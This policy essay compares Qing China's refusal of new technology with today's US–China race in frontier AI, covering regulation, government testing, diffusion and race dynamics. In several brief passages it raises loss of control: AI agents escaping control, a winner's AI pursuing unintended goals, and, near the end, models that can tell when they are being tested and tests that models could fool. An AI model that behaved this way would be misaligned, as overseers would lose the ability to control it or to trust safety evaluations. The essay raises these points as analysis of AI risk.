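The Qing state had too few officials to inspect anything complicated, so it issued blunt prohibitions or did nothing. The magistrates it relied on for information profited from hiding it. A government would face much the same principal–agent problem with AI if it could not judge how dangerous a model is and had to rely on the developer's assessment, because the developer knows far more about the model and loses money when a release is late.

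This partly describes the United States. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the federal job cuts of early 2025 targeted everyone still on probation, which meant dismissing most of the government's AI staff. They also consider current assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often wrong.

The shortage of government testers is much easier to fix than the Qing shortage, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and testing them is cheap. A government without testers may resort to crude rules, such as a 90-day waiting period, because compliance is easy to check and few people can judge whether a model is safe. Opponents of regulation are right to worry about this, but the risk is mainly a reason to hire testers. The parallel with the Qing would fail if government testers regularly found dangers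 that developers had missed or kept quiet about.

### Incumbents who protect their position

Li Hongzhang's cotton monopoly kept other Chinese investors out of the industry for a decade. An AI company could get similar protection from a licence that only the richest developers can afford. The American bills mostly burden the largest companies instead, though a common limit on the pace of development might still protect the leader. If new companies kept reaching the frontier after such rules took effect, the rules would not be keeping competitors out as Li's monopoly did.

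Incumbents also lobby against regulation. According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War" and linking to a five-point plan. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States built almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A company's interest in a story does not make it false, and Chinese developers are only months behind. But that interest is a reason to check claims about the harm a rule would do against independent evidence.

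Military officers may resemble the Qing elite more than companies do. Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, recall that the US Air Force preferred crewed bombers to long-range missiles until President Eisenhower pressured it directly. They add that many European states failed to copy Napoleon's mass armies, even after his victories, because such armies threatened the existing military hierarchy. Neither case involved a safety rule, so repealing rules would not have helped.

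### Discovering the lag too late

The Qing court learned how far its guns had fallen behind only when British warships arrived in 1840.

An AI lag is much harder to miss, at least for models that companies release. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a strong model in late January 2025. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that within days the Democratic leader in the US Senate was telling colleagues that people called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. If anything, the risk with public models is alarm over a lag that turns out to be small.

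Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way governments count planes or missiles. Public tests also leave out unreleased models, so a rival could surprise a government with one. A government would learn from testing and reporting rules what its own companies have, but not what foreign companies have. The parallel with Qing China would weaken if intelligence agencies' estimates of rivals' secret models usually matched what the rivals later released.

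### Divided authority

In 1894 China fought Japan mostly with one of its four fleets, because the others answered to different officials. American authority over AI is also divided. Private companies own the models and most of the compute, states pass their own laws, and Congress has not settled who is in charge. The competition with China is divided too. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate AI races, including races to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy.

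But historians also credit divided authority with much of Europe's success, since an inventor whom one ruler turned away could try another. Division seems to help people find new ideas but make it harder for them to act together. Competition among American AI companies has probably made their models better. But division among them would be a weakness if a group of AI agents escaped control and each company knew only part of what had happened, or if the companies needed to slow down together and none would go first.

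The comparison with the four fleets would fail if companies and agencies shared information quickly in such an emergency. If they did not, the solution would be to replace the many rules with one national rule, and a country with no rules would have the same problem.

### Good tools in untrained hands

The Beiyang Fleet lost to Japan even though its ironclads had thicker armour than any Japanese ship. The equivalent in AI would be a country that had the best models but whose companies and armed forces did not know how to use them. Safety rules could make this worse if they discouraged ordinary organisations from trying the technology.

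Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, expects the AI race to be a "diffusion marathon", won by the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy over decades. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. In his view, American security officials imagine a sprint that will be won within a few years by the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most mental work as well as people.

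His reasoning depends on AI being a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses in almost every industry and needs complementary inventions. Electricity is the standard example. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the production line around these motors. American productivity did not benefit much until the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions.

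Being first to invent a technology mattered less than having people who could put it to use across industry. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), Ding uses the example of machine tools, which cut metal parts to exact sizes. In the late nineteenth century, Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science and made very sophisticated tools, but American factories used machine tools in far more industries. Ding thinks Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but taught them theory that had little connection to industry. The United States set up public universities in every state to teach practical subjects, and within a few decades it went from fewer than 20 universities to more than 100.

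*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the theory to war, and its main case resembles the late Qing. Before the First World War, the Russian army worked hard to promote electrical technology by paying for research, training scientists and buying more electricity than anyone else in the country. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and the war cut off its imports of transformers and measuring instruments. At Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers, the Russian army had few telephones and could not encrypt its messages properly, so the Germans learned its marching orders.

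Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the failure by itself. Ding and Dafoe test this with submarines, which needed a small group of specialists instead of a whole industry. Russia had 18 modern submarines when the war began, and its best classes matched foreign ones. This suggests that the army lacked a broad base of electricians more than money or enthusiasm. This is only one comparison, and even the submarines depended on German engines, but the Jiangnan Arsenal is a similar case because it could build a good warship in a country with few other modern workshops.

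One serious doubt about applying this to AI is the timetable. Ding and Dafoe thought that if AI followed the path of electricity, its full military effect might not arrive until around the 2050s, though they noted some evidence that general-purpose technologies now bring benefits sooner. Software also spreads faster than factory wiring. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the speed of diffusion as an open question and cites an experiment in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025 while believing they were faster. Those tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may be gone, but the experiment still shows that people can misjudge how much a new tool helps them.

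The other doubt about Ding's theory is whether AI will need trained people to spread it. Engineers had to redesign factories to use the dynamo, but a sufficiently capable AI might do that kind of work itself. The theory would be seriously weakened if the country with the best models pulled far ahead in growth or military power while its rival used AI more widely.

Chinese policy is closer to Ding's advice than to the sprint. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) explains that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI into many industries, not to reach AGI. Observers disagree about how well they are doing. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in using AI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies Chinese technology, doubts in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026) that its lead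 is as large as many people assume. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) described China as weak at getting inventions into wide use.

If Ding is right, opponents of regulation should worry less about rules that delay a new model by a few weeks and more about rules that keep hospitals and small firms from using existing models. He also warns against setting technical standards too early. A government that does so may lock in methods that are soon out of date. The economist Paul David called such a government a "blind giant", powerful enough to impose a standard but too ignorant to choose a good one. This is a reasonable objection to detailed AI rules, but it applies less to a requirement that companies test for dangerous abilities with the best method available at the time.

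### Bans on a whole technology

The parallel between Qing China and frontier AI is strongest for outright refusal. The Qing court refused railways for more than twenty years, and the equivalent in AI would be a country that stopped training frontier models while its rivals continued. In the simple model of delays above, a leader that stopped completely would lose a six-month lead in about nine months.

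Hardly anyone with influence in Washington proposes a unilateral halt to frontier AI development, and even Amodei rejects a complete halt. Most of the moratoriums that Rendall and colleagues discuss would cover the whole world. A global ban would put one country behind another only if someone cheated, so the main difficulty is verification. The parallel with Qing railways would also be weaker if a country that had stopped could quickly copy or buy what it had missed, as Japan did.

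Some American rules already slow the supply of electricity, which AI needs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that new power supplies in the United States spend a decade in environmental review and permitting. He added that China had built roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. Cheap power matters to AI much as coal and railways mattered to steelmaking, so these rules are a better example of regulation causing a lag than any rule about testing models. Congress could speed up the building of power lines without giving up safety tests for AI models.

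### Differences between the two cases

Qing China was a follower, refusing technologies that other countries had already built. A country that turns down a working locomotive knows roughly what it is losing and can usually change its mind. When a leader slows its own research, its mistakes are harder to see because it is giving up something that does not exist yet. But if the United States fell behind, it might still be able to copy the leader. The technology analyst Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes at length, notes that Chinese companies publish many of their models and that some American companies use them. A Chinese company that took the lead might stop publishing, though.

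China is the follower in AI today, and its companies want as many American chips as they can get. The main obstacle is the American government, whereas in 1840 Britain, the stronger country, forced China to trade.

The Qing army fell behind over several generations, so no single decision caused its defeat in the Opium War. The gap in frontier AI is only about six months, so a country could lose its lead through one long delay, but it could also reverse a mistake before the damage became permanent.

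The most important difference is that most Qing restrictions protected the dynasty from its subjects or from foreigners, while safety rules are meant to protect a country from its own technology. An army that adopts an unreliable system may be the first to be harmed by it. Daniels and Chang criticise the idea that whoever uses the most AI soonest will win, because it ignores accidents and new weaknesses. For example, an enemy who tampers with a system's training data can change how it behaves in battle. Daniels and Chang therefore want armed forces to invest in testing. Good inspection would also have made the Beiyang Fleet stronger, since some of its shells contained cement.

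China's requirement that frontier AI systems "uphold core socialist values", described in Drexel's *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), is the current rule that most resembles a Qing restriction. It protects a political order, but Chinese companies have still stayed within months of American ones. Aschenbrenner thought the Communist Party might one day see AI as a threat and stifle it, but he advised Americans not to count on that.

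### Decades of progress in a few years

Aschenbrenner gives the best reason to think that a short delay in AI could do more harm than a long delay did in the nineteenth century. He expects AI to improve itself rapidly and become superintelligent once it can do the work of AI researchers. Billions of automated scientists could then make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had dug in. The American-led coalition had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better night sights, a lead that he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

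A century in a decade is ten times the normal speed, so each month of lead would be worth ten.

| Lead on the calendar | Progress it represents at ten times normal speed | A past gap of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | Slightly less than the age difference between the fleets at the Yalu |
| 2–3 years | 20–30 years | The coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991 |
| 10 years | 100 years | The ballistics that Qing gunners lacked in 1840 |

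On these figures, today's six-month lead would be much smaller than the winning side's lead in the Gulf War. It would still be large enough to matter, since newer guns helped Japan win at the Yalu. Aschenbrenner adds that if AI improved fast enough, a lead of only months could be decisive, perhaps because the leader could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking. He also thinks a superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear submarines and destroy its ability to retaliate.

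The argument depends on new designs becoming weapons very quickly. Armies have to build equipment, train with it and reorganise around it. The Qing failed at this, and Ding thinks it takes decades. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the factories too. That may eventually be right, but the robot factories would have to be built first, and a rival could catch up in the meantime.

The lead also has to last. Drexel points out that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for only four years, and he thinks diplomacy did more than superiority to win the Cold War. Wang expects Chinese companies to follow closely if an American one builds superintelligence. Aschenbrenner himself feared that poor security would let China steal the key methods or the models, in which case months of extra speed would gain the United States little. Still, it would have mattered enormously if Nazi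 Germany had got the bomb first, as the Lowy Institute article notes, so the nuclear case does not show that a short lead is harmless.

Aschenbrenner wants a large lead so that the United States can use part of it for safety when the danger is greatest, for example by delaying for six months to make sure its systems are under control. But the current lead is roughly six months. His plan therefore requires a much bigger lead than the United States has, or measures that slow China down at the same time.

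### A race that harms its winner

Rendall and colleagues argue that building powerful AI without regard for safety is quicker than building it safely, so a race rewards whoever takes the most risk. Racing also makes companies secretive and leaves them less time to work out how to make an AI pursue the goals they intend. If the winner's AI pursues other goals and is much cleverer than its makers, they may be unable to stop it. The country that came first would then lose control along with everyone else.

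Britain faced no such danger from the *Nemesis*. The steamship could sink or explode, but it could not take control of the Royal Navy. In every nineteenth-century case, having better weapons made a country safer. Qing history is therefore no guide to the outcome that worries Rendall and his co-authors most.

They also doubt that an American victory would go as Aschenbrenner hopes. He assumes that China would not attack while falling behind, that the United States could then make China accept its safety rules, and that American leaders would care enough about safety to write them. They add that a government with superintelligence might use it against its own citizens.

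Their warning about war is less certain than their warning about losing control. They accept that a country is unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, though it might if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that arms races do not reliably cause wars, and cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who thinks the AI competition is not a true arms race, partly because military spending on AI is growing too slowly.

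### What each side must show

Some invented numbers show where the two sides differ. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 to a country, losing control of AI is worth 0, and coming second is worth *V*. A country that races has an 80% chance of coming first and a 15% chance of a disaster. A country that accepts long delays has a 60% chance of coming first and a 5% chance of a disaster. Their expected results are:

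Racing: 0.85 × (80 + 0.2*V*) = 68 + 0.17*V*
Long delays: 0.95 × (60 + 0.4*V*) = 57 + 0.38*V*

The delays are the better choice if *V* is above about 52. People who think coming second means permanent domination by a dictatorship will put *V* near zero and race, while those who think it means living beside a stronger rival, as France lived beside Britain, will put it much higher and accept the delays. If racing raised the risk of disaster only from 5% to 6%, *V* would have to be above about 95 to justify the delays.

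People who favour racing therefore have to show that AI will soon speed up its own development, that a lead of months can become lasting power before the rival copies the technology, and that the rule they oppose would use up a large part of that lead. Evidence that regulation slows innovation in general does not establish any of these three claims.

People who favour long delays have to show that the extra time would make a disaster much less likely, and that a less careful rival would not cause the same disaster a few months later. Their case is much stronger with an agreement between rival countries, because stopping alone could just change which country loses control.

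Rules that only slightly lower the chance of coming first need only a small safety benefit to be worthwhile. Suppose testing requirements lowered that chance from 80% to 78%. Even if coming second were worth nothing, the requirements would be worthwhile if they cut the risk of disaster from 15% to below about 12.8%. Nobody knows whether tests would do that much, because current tests are imperfect and some models can tell when they are being tested. A test that developers or models could easily fool would not justify even a small drop in the chance of coming first.
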